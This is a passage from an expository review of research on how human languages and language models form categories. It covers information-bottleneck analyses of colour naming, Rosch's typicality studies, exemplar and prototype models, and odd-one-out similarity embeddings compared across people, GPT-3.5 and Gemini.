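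If we plot the accuracy of the best possible system for each β against its complexity, we get a curve that no system can rise above. A system's distance below the curve is its efficiency loss, (F − F*)/β, where F* is the lowest possible F. This is roughly how much less accurate the system is than the best one of the same complexity. The sensible language lies almost exactly on the curve, and the silly one lies about 0.465 bits below it. The one-word system is also on the curve, at the bottom end, so a language can be perfectly efficient even if it conveys nothing about colour.

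### How close real languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the World Color Survey's 110 languages and American English. For each of the 330 chips, they took q(w|m) to be the share of speakers who gave it that name. They modelled perceptual noise as a bell-shaped cloud around the chip's position c in CIELAB:

m(u) ∝ exp(−‖u − c‖² / 2σ²)

They set σ² to 64, which corresponds to a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart.

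The prior is harder to set, because nobody knows how often people need to talk about each colour. The researchers inferred it from the naming data. For each language they found the prior that makes its words as informative as possible about the chips, then averaged these priors across languages. This could make the test circular, so they estimated the prior from four-fifths of the languages, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every language had been scored. They excluded fifteen languages from this analysis because some chips had too few answers.

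On average, the languages fell 0.18 bits short of the curve. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, which places the languages on the steep part of the curve, where added complexity gains the most accuracy. Their categories also resembled the optimal ones, with an average mismatch of 0.18 on a scale from 0 (identical naming patterns) to 1 (unrelated patterns). An older theory, which measures complexity by the number of major terms, had a mismatch of 0.47. It predicts sharp boundaries, so it can't account for chips that speakers name inconsistently.

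As β gradually rises, new categories appear in the optimal systems one at a time, faintly at first, which also gives a possible history of colour terms. For example, Agarabi (Papua New Guinea) and Dyimini (Ivory Coast) both have six major categories, but Agarabi speakers agree less about blue, and the model places their language slightly earlier. The categories appear in roughly the order Berlin and Kay proposed, except that the model predicts yellow emerges first, whereas the simplest languages in the survey have black, white and red but no dominant yellow.

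To check whether any reasonable-looking system would come close to the curve, the researchers slid each language's categories around the hue axis, as in the convexity test. They found that 93 per cent of the real systems were more efficient than all 39 of their shifted versions. The figure was 98 per cent with a uniform prior, which does not depend on the naming data. They also built 1,800 artificial systems from randomly placed soft blobs. These fell 0.33 bits short of the curve on average, only 0.15 bits worse than real languages. A small efficiency loss is therefore fairly easy to achieve, so the shifted systems are the stronger evidence. English has a loss of 0.42 bits, which is worse than the average random system, but the prior comes mostly from languages with fewer colour terms and may not suit English.

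### What changes with the assumptions

Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with other priors, noise levels and colour spaces.

| Assumption | Efficiency loss (bits) | Category mismatch | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| Uniform prior | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| Prior from photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Less noise (σ² = 36) | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| More noise (σ² = 500) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.77 |
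| CIELUV in place of CIELAB | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

Languages stay near the curve in every row, but the match between real and predicted categories depends heavily on the prior. Without a prior inferred from naming data, the mismatch roughly doubles. The prior from photographs gives more weight to colours that appear often in objects. The researchers doubt it because it implies that people rarely need to mention black or white. Nobody has measured the true prior, so it's hard to say how much of the main model's good fit reflects real communicative needs.

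The value of β, the weight given to accuracy relative to simplicity, depends on the assumed level of perceptual noise (σ²). Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that languages favour accuracy only slightly over simplicity, but β averages 1.77 when σ² = 500, a level used in earlier studies. Their conclusion holds only if their estimate of perceptual noise is about right.

The choice of chips may also affect the results. Each chip has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness, and this maximum varies, so the chips form an uneven shape in CIELAB. Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute the advantage of real systems over shifted ones to the fit between categories and this shape, and they suspect that the shape also causes the mistake about yellow. *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* (Witzel, 2016) suggests that apparent universals in a study of colour naming among the Hadza,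 a community in Tanzania, could come from uncontrolled differences in saturation between the samples. Such differences could also explain part of the efficiency result. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with chips of equal saturation and checking whether the shifted systems still do worse.

Averaging over speakers is another simplification. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names across the group. Averaging such answers would make the boundaries between colours look soft even if every speaker drew them sharply. The model would then describe the community rather than any one person's colour categories.

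### Thirty-nine language models name colours in English

Nobody trains language models to minimise F, so they can be used to test whether efficient naming needs human eyes or human conversation. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) gave 39 models the 330 chips one at a time and asked them to name each colour from a list of 14 names, including "red", "blue", "peach" and "maroon". Most of the models received each colour as red, green and blue values, and some also received it as an image.

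Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English system of colour names, but many other models produced simpler systems or no coherent categories. Larger models generally did better, as did models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), yet an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters still did poorly. Some models that did not reproduce the English system produced categories resembling those of other languages, such as Mayoruna, a language of Peru.

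Imel and Zaslavsky also tested versions of one model, Olmo 2 32B, saved at different points in its training. Its match with English improved only slightly during the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion tokens. The match then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, whose data included examples of instructions. One explanation is that the model had already learned much of what it needed to know about colours but did not use it to answer the question. If so, a low score in this test is weak evidence that a model lacks colour concepts.

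Even the best models did much worse when colours were given as CIELAB coordinates. Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a difference between how people and language models represent colour. But people don't see colours as CIELAB coordinates, and few could name a colour from them. The models may simply have been trained on far more text with red, green and blue values.

### Passing invented words down a chain

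A model that names colours well in English may only be reproducing its training text. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore adapted an experiment that Xu and colleagues ran with people in 2013. Each participant learned invented words for a few colours, then named all 330 colour chips, and the next participant learned from some of those answers. Because learners see only a few examples, they must use their expectations to guess the rest, and these guesses gradually reshape the naming system. In theory, if all learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and start from the same expectations, the system at the end of a long chain of learners reflects those expectations alone. The human chains started with random naming systems, which became efficient over time.

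The first generation of models was given random pairings of colours and words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", with six examples per word. The prompt presented the colours as numbers called "features" and never mentioned colour. The model then labelled all 330 chips, with the examples and its ten most recent answers in view, and a random sample of its labels went to the next generation. The chains ran for up to 13 generations with two to six words, as in the human experiment, and an additional version used 14 words.

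The researchers ran this with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. All four models' naming systems moved close to the curve within about four generations, but only Gemini's final systems covered the range of complexity found across human languages. The other three ended up at the low end. This difference matters because a chain can reach the low end just by losing words. As it approaches a useless one-word system, its efficiency loss can shrink. When the researchers tried four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains collapsed to a single word.

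Gemini also passed stricter tests. Shifting its final systems around the hue axis made them significantly less efficient, but the results for the other models were less clear. In the 14-word version, Imel and Zaslavsky compared the models with a simple rule that gives each chip the label of the nearest example in red, green and blue values. Gemini scored higher than the rule on both efficiency and similarity to human languages, while the other three models matched human languages less well than the rule did. A nearest-example rule that measured distance in CIELAB would be harder to beat, because the efficiency score depends on CIELAB distances.

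The gap between Gemini and the other models may have more to do with memory than with concepts. The 14-word version requires a model to use 84 examples at once, and when the researchers asked the models to repeat the labels they had just seen, only Gemini sometimes reached 80 per cent accuracy. The researchers also used Google's own system to restrict Gemini's output, but picked the other models' answers from the probabilities of the allowed words. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is still unusual.

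Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and aren't just mimicking their training data. The invented words rule out simple copying of English names. But colours are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1, so a model could identify such numbers as colours without being told and, as with the colour wheel, rely on its training text. The researchers used only this format for the colour chains because the models had done so badly with CIELAB.

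A better test of a general bias uses something that people rarely describe in numbers. Imel and Zaslavsky used 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini did poorly when given the sizes and angles as numbers, but when given images, its four categories became more compact over the generations. This is preliminary evidence that the tendency extends beyond colour, though Imel and Zaslavsky did not measure whether these category systems were efficient.

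### Where the efficiency might come from

Colour naming could be efficient without speakers aiming for efficiency. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it saw. The networks developed systems with trade-offs much like those of human languages, but only when they used discrete symbols. The researchers conclude that efficiency is a general property of discrete communication and needs no special human biology. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* also finds that very simple learning from reward can produce near-optimal divisions of colour. These results weaken the case for a special human drive towards compression, but are compatible with the claim that languages end up near the curve.

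Researchers also disagree about whether efficiency arises when people learn words or when they use them. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) examines the argument that learners only push languages towards simplicity, so the pressure to be informative must come from conversation. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) support a role for both. Their neural networks most clearly reached efficient, human-like colour-naming systems when they combined learning across generations with communication. Learning alone, communication alone and the idea that convex categories are easier to learn all explained such systems less well.

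Gemini's chains seem to contradict this, because they involved learning without any communication. But Gemini, unlike Carlsson and colleagues' networks, was trained on billions of sentences that people wrote to be understood, and it may have absorbed the effects of communication from them. If so, its chains can't separate the two explanations. The human chains have the same problem, since every participant already spoke a language. Many of these studies also share assumptions. Imel and Zaslavsky score their models with the 2018 prior and noise model, and *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* uses both too, so an error in either could affect all of them.

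## Birds, fruit and furniture: categories in people and in language models

Some reds are better examples of red than others, perhaps because of how human colour vision works. But vision can't explain why a chair seems a better example of furniture than a vase. In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked whether everyday categories, like colours, have best examples at their centres. An older tradition, going back to Aristotle, defined a category by a list of required features, so anything with all of them was a full member and no member was better than another.

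### Good and poor examples

In 1973 Rosch had people rate how well 48 items, six from each of eight categories, matched their idea of the category. The ratings were reliable and predicted how quickly people could verify sentences such as "A robin is a bird". But she had picked the items to cover a wide range. For a larger study, *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she chose the categories by rule, starting from concrete nouns that are common in written English. The resulting ten categories were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing.

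For each category, 209 students rated 50 to 60 items from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one, or not a member at all). The instructions explained that a German shepherd is a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese, regardless of which one you would rather own. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* lists items in order of typicality, from chair and table down to picture and vase for furniture, and from orange and banana down to date and tomato for fruit.

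Such ratings might only show that people can rank things when asked, so Rosch also measured reaction times. She gave people a category name and, two seconds later, a pair of pictures or words, and they had to say as fast as possible whether the two were the same. In her earlier experiments with colours, getting the name first had sped up responses to identical pairs of good examples and slowed responses to identical pairs of poor ones. She found a very similar effect with objects when "same" meant "in the same category", but not when it meant "physically identical". The word "furniture" seems to bring to mind something more like a chair than a vase, at least when the category matters to the task.

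Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that members of a category are more typical when they share more attributes with its other members and fewer with other categories. They asked people to list the attributes of items that others had rated for typicality, and the ratings correlated strongly with this kind of overlap. On this account, no single attribute has to belong to every member.

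### Blurred edges

If membership depends on overlap, some items should be neither clearly in nor clearly out. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, showed 30 students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked them in two sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions. The changed answers are stronger evidence of unclear membership, because students could disagree with each other even if each had a sharp boundary in a slightly different place.

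The psychologist James Hampton found many more borderline cases. His participants barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges, according to *Nature of Categories*. Hampton later used McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to test a simple model in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998). In this model, a person compares an item with an idealised member of the category and answers "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. If typicality measures the same similarity, the share of "yes" answers should rise with typicality and never fall.

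The data mostly fit such a curve, but the exceptions were systematic. Unfamiliarity and loose associations with the category affected typicality ratings. An item's appearance tended to raise its typicality, whereas its underlying nature tended to make people accept it as a member.

Lance Rips had argued in 1989 that such gaps show that similarity does not decide membership. He asked people to imagine, for example, a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such cases, 63 per cent put the object in the category that varies more in size (here, pizza), but 69 per cent found it more similar to the category that varies less. Hampton replies that membership may still depend on similarity, with a stricter threshold for coins than for pizzas. In his own experiments, people often followed similarity even where a biological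 rule should have decided. Only a third said that an animal born to two zebras was really a zebra when a special diet had made it look and behave like a horse. He accepts that some concepts, such as "grandmother", depend on a definition rather than on resemblance to a typical example.

### One centre or many remembered examples

Typicality and blurred edges both suggest a cluster, but a mind could store a cluster in two ways. In a prototype model, it keeps only the average member and puts each new item in the category whose average is nearest. In an exemplar model, it keeps the individual examples and compares the new item with all of them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed a model of the second kind in 1978, and in 1986 Robert Nosofsky combined it with Shepard's work on similarity. In Nosofsky's model, the probability that a person puts item x in category A and not in category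 B is

P(A | x) = Σ(a in A) s(x, a) / [Σ(a in A) s(x, a) + Σ(b in B) s(x, b)]

where s(x, a) = e^(−c·d(x, a)) is the similarity between x and a stored example a. The distance d can give more weight to dimensions that the person attends to, and c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

The exponential comes from Shepard, who reported in 1987 that generalisation in people and pigeons falls off in roughly this way for colours, sounds and shapes. He also explained why it should. Suppose a bird learns that one berry is edible, and that edible berries cover an unknown stretch of some dimension, such as size. If the stretch has length m and could lie anywhere that includes the first berry, it also includes a second berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/m (or 0 if m is less than d). The bird must average over the lengths it considers possible. If their probability density is c²m·e^(−cm),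 which makes very short and very long stretches unlikely, the average is

s(d) = ∫ c²m·e^(−cm)·(1 − d/m) dm = ∫ c²(m − d)·e^(−cm) dm = e^(−cd)

with both integrals running from d to infinity. The last step replaces m − d with u, which leaves e^(−cd) times the integral of c²u·e^(−cu) from 0 to infinity, and that integral equals 1. Other plausible distributions of length give similar curves, though not exactly exponential ones.

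The two models usually agree, but they can disagree when a category has an unusual member. Suppose someone knows three birds and three mammals, and sorts animals only by size, on a made-up scale. The birds are a sparrow at 0, a robin at 1 and an emu at 8. The mammals are a fox at 5, a sheep at 6 and a deer at 7. The person now sees an ostrich, which is at 9. In this example, c is 1.

| Stored animal | Category | Distance to the ostrich | Similarity |
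|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | bird | 9 | 0.0001 |
| robin | bird | 8 | 0.0003 |
| emu | bird | 1 | 0.3679 |
| fox | mammal | 4 | 0.0183 |
| sheep | mammal | 3 | 0.0498 |
| deer | mammal | 2 | 0.1353 |

The average bird is at 3 and the average mammal at 6, so the prototype model classifies the ostrich as a mammal. If we apply Nosofsky's formula to the two averages, the probability of "bird" is e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−3)), or 5 per cent. If we apply it to all six examples instead, the similarities add up to 0.368 for birds and 0.203 for mammals. The probability of "bird" is then 64 per cent, because the person remembers the emu, which is close to the ostrich.

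That answer depends on c. With c = 0.5, distant examples count for more, the probability of "bird" falls to 47 per cent, and the two models give the same answer again. With c = 1, the exemplar model also classifies items at both ends of the scale as birds and those between them as mammals, so its bird category is not a convex region, which a nearest-prototype rule with equal weights cannot produce.

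Rosch's typicality ratings don't distinguish prototype models from exemplar models, because an item near the average is usually also near many stored examples. Experiments that teach people artificial categories are sharper tests. Most have favoured exemplar models, but about 30 used the same design, in which people repeatedly see a handful of poorly separated items. This makes the individual items easy to memorise and an average of little use. In 1998 David Smith and John Paul Minda found that prototype models did better early in learning and for larger, more coherent categories, while exemplar models did better after long practice with small, irregular ones. In 2000 Gert Storms and colleagues compared the two on everyday nouns and found that measures based on examples predicted people's responses somewhat better, although the 1998 results might have suggested the opposite. People may use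 both, depending on how many examples they know and how well they remember them.

### Clustering the same words in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, accepted at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the ratings from these studies and compared them with more than 40 language models. They used 48 items from Rosch's first study, 552 from her second and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg's. The largest model has 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. GPT-5 and Claude are missing because outsiders can't copy their internal states.

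Shani and colleagues took two kinds of embedding from each model. The static embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word before the first layer. For the contextual embedding, they put the word into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded its activations at every layer, averaging across tokens if the word had more than one. They then grouped the embeddings using k-means, with as many clusters as there were human categories.

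To compare clusters with categories, they used adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Ordinary mutual information tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the clusters mean nothing, and AMI corrects for this:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the mutual information between the two groupings, H is the average of their entropies, and E is the mutual information we would expect if we kept the cluster sizes and assigned the items to clusters at random. Some versions use the larger entropy instead of the average. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

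Suppose people sort robin, sparrow, hammer and saw into birds and tools. If every item has its own cluster, we can infer an item's category from its cluster, so I is 1 bit. This holds however the items are assigned to clusters, so E is also 1 and AMI is 0. With two clusters of two, random assignment recovers the categories one time in three, so E is 1/3. The correct clusters score (1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1. Clusters that each mix a bird with a tool score (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

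All the models did better than chance. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. The second figure is slightly inflated because they picked that layer by its score. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The categories also appear early in training. In the open model OLMo-7B, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

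These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists static scores by model and data set. None of the scores in the appendix exceeds 0.29, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores between 0.004 and 0.033, which is barely above chance. The same table contains negative values of normalised mutual information, a related measure that can't be negative. BERT-large does well in both sets of figures, so its strong performance relative to other models looks more reliable than the size of any model's score.

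### Is a robin more of a bird than a penguin?

Clusters can match human categories without having the same centres. Shani and colleagues tested this by computing the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlating the results with people's typicality ratings. These are Spearman correlations for the static embeddings of six of the systems:

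| System | Type | 48 items | 552 items | 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | fixed word lists | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | decoder | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | decoder | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

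A decoder, the usual design for chatbots, learns to predict the next token from the previous ones. An encoder learns to produce a useful representation of its input. BERT, for instance, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and CLIP learns to match captions with photographs. In a smaller test on models with similar training data, encoders still matched human categories better than decoders did. Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding and generating language may need different mechanisms.

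RoBERTa makes that explanation doubtful. It has nearly the same design and training goal as BERT, yet its static embeddings carry almost no information about typicality. Word2Vec, which has no layers, does better than BERT. Perhaps a decoder's static embeddings don't need to carry much meaning, because its dozens of layers can add more.

Later layers don't improve the results on this test. At the layer where each model's clusters best matched human categories, BERT's correlations dropped to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, and most decoders' correlations also stayed below 0.15. Shani and colleagues conclude that models lose the structure within categories at the layers that separate categories best. They may be right, but comparing an item with a category's name tests prototypes only indirectly. The word "furniture" appears in different sentences from "chair" and may not lie at the centre of the furniture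 words.

The appendix describes the measure differently, as similarity to the centre of a cluster. Also according to the appendix, higher human scores mean less typical items. Agreement would then produce negative correlations, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the scales. A more direct test would measure each item's distance to the average of its category and, separately, its summed similarity to the other members, as the two psychological models require.

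Shani and colleagues did no steering, so neither the clusters nor the correlations show that the models use this geometry.

### Do people compress badly?

The paper's most striking claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues adapt the information bottleneck, the method that scores colour names on cost and accuracy. Their score for a grouping of n items, where lower is better, is

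L = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + β · (1/n) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē_c‖²

The first part, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is, and it depends only on the group sizes, n_c. The second part, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding, eᵢ, and the centre of its group, ē_c. With β set to 1, k-means clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve nuance and support flexible thinking.

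Rosch's students supplied ratings rather than coordinates, so the formula can only score human categories using the positions a language model gives the words. K-means also works by minimising distortion. The human grouping is one of the groupings it could return, so with the same number of groups, a perfect search can never do worse than people on this part of the score. In practice, k-means can get stuck on a poor solution, but it still has a large built-in advantage.

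A made-up example shows how much the choice of space matters. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, an ostrich at 5 and a horse at 6. People's judgements place them at 0, 1, 2 and 6. K-means with two clusters groups the ostrich with the horse in the model's space but with the other birds in people's space.

| Grouping | Complexity | L in the model's space | L in people's space |
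|---|---|---|---|
| robin, sparrow / ostrich, horse | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| robin, sparrow, ostrich / horse | 0.81 | 4.31 | 1.31 |

Each grouping scores much better than the other in the space it came from. A researcher who saw only the left-hand column of scores would conclude that people compress badly, and one who saw only the right-hand column would conclude the same about the model.

The complexity part also puts the human categories at a disadvantage, at least in the larger Rosch study. The complexity of ten groups is highest when they are equal in size, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Rosch chose 50 to 60 items per category, so the design of her experiment puts her categories close to that maximum. K-means can make a few large clusters and several small ones, which lowers the complexity.

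Comparing models on this score is also risky. Doubling every coordinate in a space quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged, so β = 1 means something different for each model unless researchers first put all the embeddings on a common scale. The advantage that Shani and colleagues find for encoders, and for static over contextual embeddings, could partly reflect fewer or smaller coordinates. They also found no significant link between L and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 13 models (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). They take this as a sign that human inefficiency serves flexibility, but a comparison among models can't explain why people have the categories they have.

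The claim could still be true. To test it, researchers could cluster the words in one model's space, then score those clusters and the human categories in another model's space. If the clusters also scored badly, the human categories' poor score would mostly reflect being scored in a space they didn't come from. Researchers could also measure how similar people find Rosch's items and use those measurements to score a model's clusters.

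### Why colour names look efficient and furniture does not

Zaslavsky and colleagues reported that colour naming is nearly optimal. Shani and colleagues seem to find the reverse for everyday nouns, but they measured something different. The colour study measured how much information a word gives a listener, using a space designed to match human perception. *From Tokens to Thoughts* does not include a listener, and it replaces the information a word conveys with how widely a group's members are spread in a model's space. People's words could be nearly optimal for talking to other people and still score poorly on that measure.

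Rosch's items also differ from the colour chips. Speakers named all 330 chips freely, so their words show how a language divides a whole domain. Rosch chose ten categories herself and listed items under each, leaving out everything that belonged to none of them. Her lists also don't measure how often people need to mention a sofa or a squash.

In 2020 Zaslavsky and colleagues extended their method to animals and household objects and again found signs of efficient coding, which suggests that colour is not a special case. Imel and Zaslavsky found, using invented colour words, that models can also compress as people do when they name things. Those models had to produce words for someone else to learn from, whereas Shani and colleagues used a separate program to group the models' embeddings and never asked a model to sort anything.

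## 1,854 everyday objects compared three at a time

Rosch gave her students the categories, so we can't learn from her ratings which properties people would use to compare objects if nobody suggested any. In the odd-one-out task, people choose the properties themselves. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Most people would presumably pick the flamingo because it is the only living thing, but someone who notices that the car is red might pair it with the flamingo and pick the suit.

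*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used this task to look for the main properties behind people's choices. The objects came from THINGS, a database with 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, including aardvarks and zucchini.

When comparing three objects, people don't have to decide whether a similarity deserves a 2 or a 3, as Ekman's participants did. The task also works for machines. A chatbot can answer in words, and for an image-recognition network, researchers can compute the similarity of each pair from its activations and treat the object outside the most similar pair as its choice. The drawback is that 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets. Even 4.7 million judgements cover only 0.44 per cent of them, so researchers need a model to predict the rest.

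### From choices to coordinates

Hebart and colleagues' method, sparse positive similarity embedding, gives every object a list of coordinates that can't be negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. Here are made-up coordinates for the three objects:

| Object | Animal | Man-made | Red or pink |
|---|---|---|---|
| flamingo | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| suit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

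The dot product is 1.5 for suit and car, 0.5 for flamingo and car, and 0 for flamingo and suit. A softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which builds on the same embedding, writes the probability that object k is the odd one out as

P(k) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

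For the flamingo, this is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65 + 1) = 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the suit and 0.14 for the car. To see how much a dimension matters to a choice, we can delete it and recompute. Without the colour column, the probability of picking the suit falls to 0.15.

In practice, the coordinates are unknown and the choices are known. The computer starts with 100 random coordinates per object and adjusts them to minimise

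−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ |x|

The first sum runs over the judgements. The second runs over all the coordinates and is a penalty, with strength λ, that pushes most of them to zero. At the end, the researchers discard any dimension on which no object reaches 0.1.

The penalty and the ban on negative numbers make the dimensions easier to interpret. Rotating all the points around the origin leaves every dot product the same but can change the penalty, so we can use the penalty to set the axes, which the choices alone don't determine. For example, an object at (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating it 45 degrees moves it to (0.71, 0.71), where the penalty is 1.41. Without negative coordinates, two objects can't count as similar merely because both lack something. The dot product therefore resembles the first term of Tversky's formula, the one for shared features, and leaves out the features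 that only one object has.

The method assumes that the third object doesn't change how similar the other two are. This is doubtful if attention shifts between comparisons, as it seemed to with Jamaica and Cuba. In that case, the coordinates describe an average over many contexts.

### Sixty-six dimensions of human similarity

The first embedding used about 1.46 million judgements and had 49 dimensions. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* later reported 5.5 million judgements collected online. Removing careless participants left 4,699,160 judgements from 12,340 people, which produced an embedding with 66 dimensions.

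People disagree about many triplets, so no map could predict every choice. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by giving the same triplets to many people and measuring how consistent their answers are. The ceiling is 67.2 per cent, and guessing would score 33.3 per cent. The 66 dimensions correctly predict 64.1 per cent of the judgements left out of the fit. Researchers also collected choices for every possible triplet of 48 objects, and the embedding's predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones.

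People have to name the dimensions the computer finds by looking at the objects with the highest values on each one and saying what they share. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) reports that participants gave consistent labels to most of the original 49. The later set includes dimensions for animals, food and electronics, as well as "red", "tubular" and "disgusting". Riesenhuber also notes that the study covered only concrete objects. Nobody knows yet whether abstract concepts such as justice or inflation would divide into dimensions as neatly.

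### The same triplets for GPT-3.5 and Gemini

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the human triplets to two models from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a dictionary-style description, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers then fitted a separate embedding to each model's answers, so the first three rows below show how well each embedding predicts the choices of the agent it was fitted to.

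| Measure | People | Gemini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Correlation on 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Objects placed in the right category | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

For the last row, Du and colleagues applied the prototype rule to 1,112 objects in 18 categories, leaving each object out of its category's average when classifying it. Guessing would score about 10 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored higher than Gemini even though it was given no images of the objects.

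Du and colleagues report that the embeddings reach 95 per cent of the ceiling for people, 86 for Gemini and 87 for GPT-3.5. But guessing alone gets halfway to the ceiling, and the embeddings close 91 per cent of the remaining gap for people and about 74 per cent for each model. The models' ceilings are oddly low. Du and colleagues set the models to answer with almost no randomness, so repeating a question should nearly always have produced the same answer. Perhaps something else varied between repetitions, such as the order of the objects.

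Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for the models to match the human number, so the equal counts aren't a finding. When they compared individual dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. A correlation of 0.4 across 1,854 objects is far beyond chance, but two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16 per cent of their variance.

Dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport appear in all three sets. The models also have dimensions for narrower categories that people's choices did not produce, including vegetables, headwear and livestock. "White", "red", "black", "tubular" and "spherical" appear only in the human set. Sometimes one human dimension corresponds to two in a model, or two correspond to one. Gemini, for example, has separate dimensions for fluids and containers where the human set has one for fluids, and its insect dimension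 combines the human ones for animals and disgusting things.

GPT-3.5 had little chance to show a colour dimension because it was given dictionary definitions, which rarely mention an object's colour. When the researchers used descriptions of the particular photographs, its answers became more human-like. Gemini saw the colours and still had no specific dimension for red or black, which is better evidence of a difference from people. This difference may still reflect what a model attends to rather than what it can represent, since Du and colleagues think prompts that emphasise an attribute such as redness could bring the choices closer to people's.

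People saw photographs while GPT-3.5 read words, so differences between their results could come from the materials as well as from the agents. People who compare words would be a fairer match for a text model. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* provides such data, with over 1.3 million human judgements of 1,388 nouns, which yielded 50 dimensions.

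The labels are a weaker part of the evidence. Ten of the authors named the models' dimensions after looking at 12 pictures for each, and the lead authors chose the final names. They almost certainly remembered the list of human dimensions, which could have influenced the names. Still, they couldn't make sense of dimensions fitted to random representations, so the method doesn't produce readable dimensions regardless of its input.

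A map made from answers can also differ from a map of the model's internal state. Du and colleagues checked this in two open models, using the 48 objects. The similarities from answers and from activations correlated at 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which accepts images. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched people's much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). However, its activations came from the part of the model that processes images, and the later layers that produce the answer may arrange the objects differently.

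### Networks trained only on images

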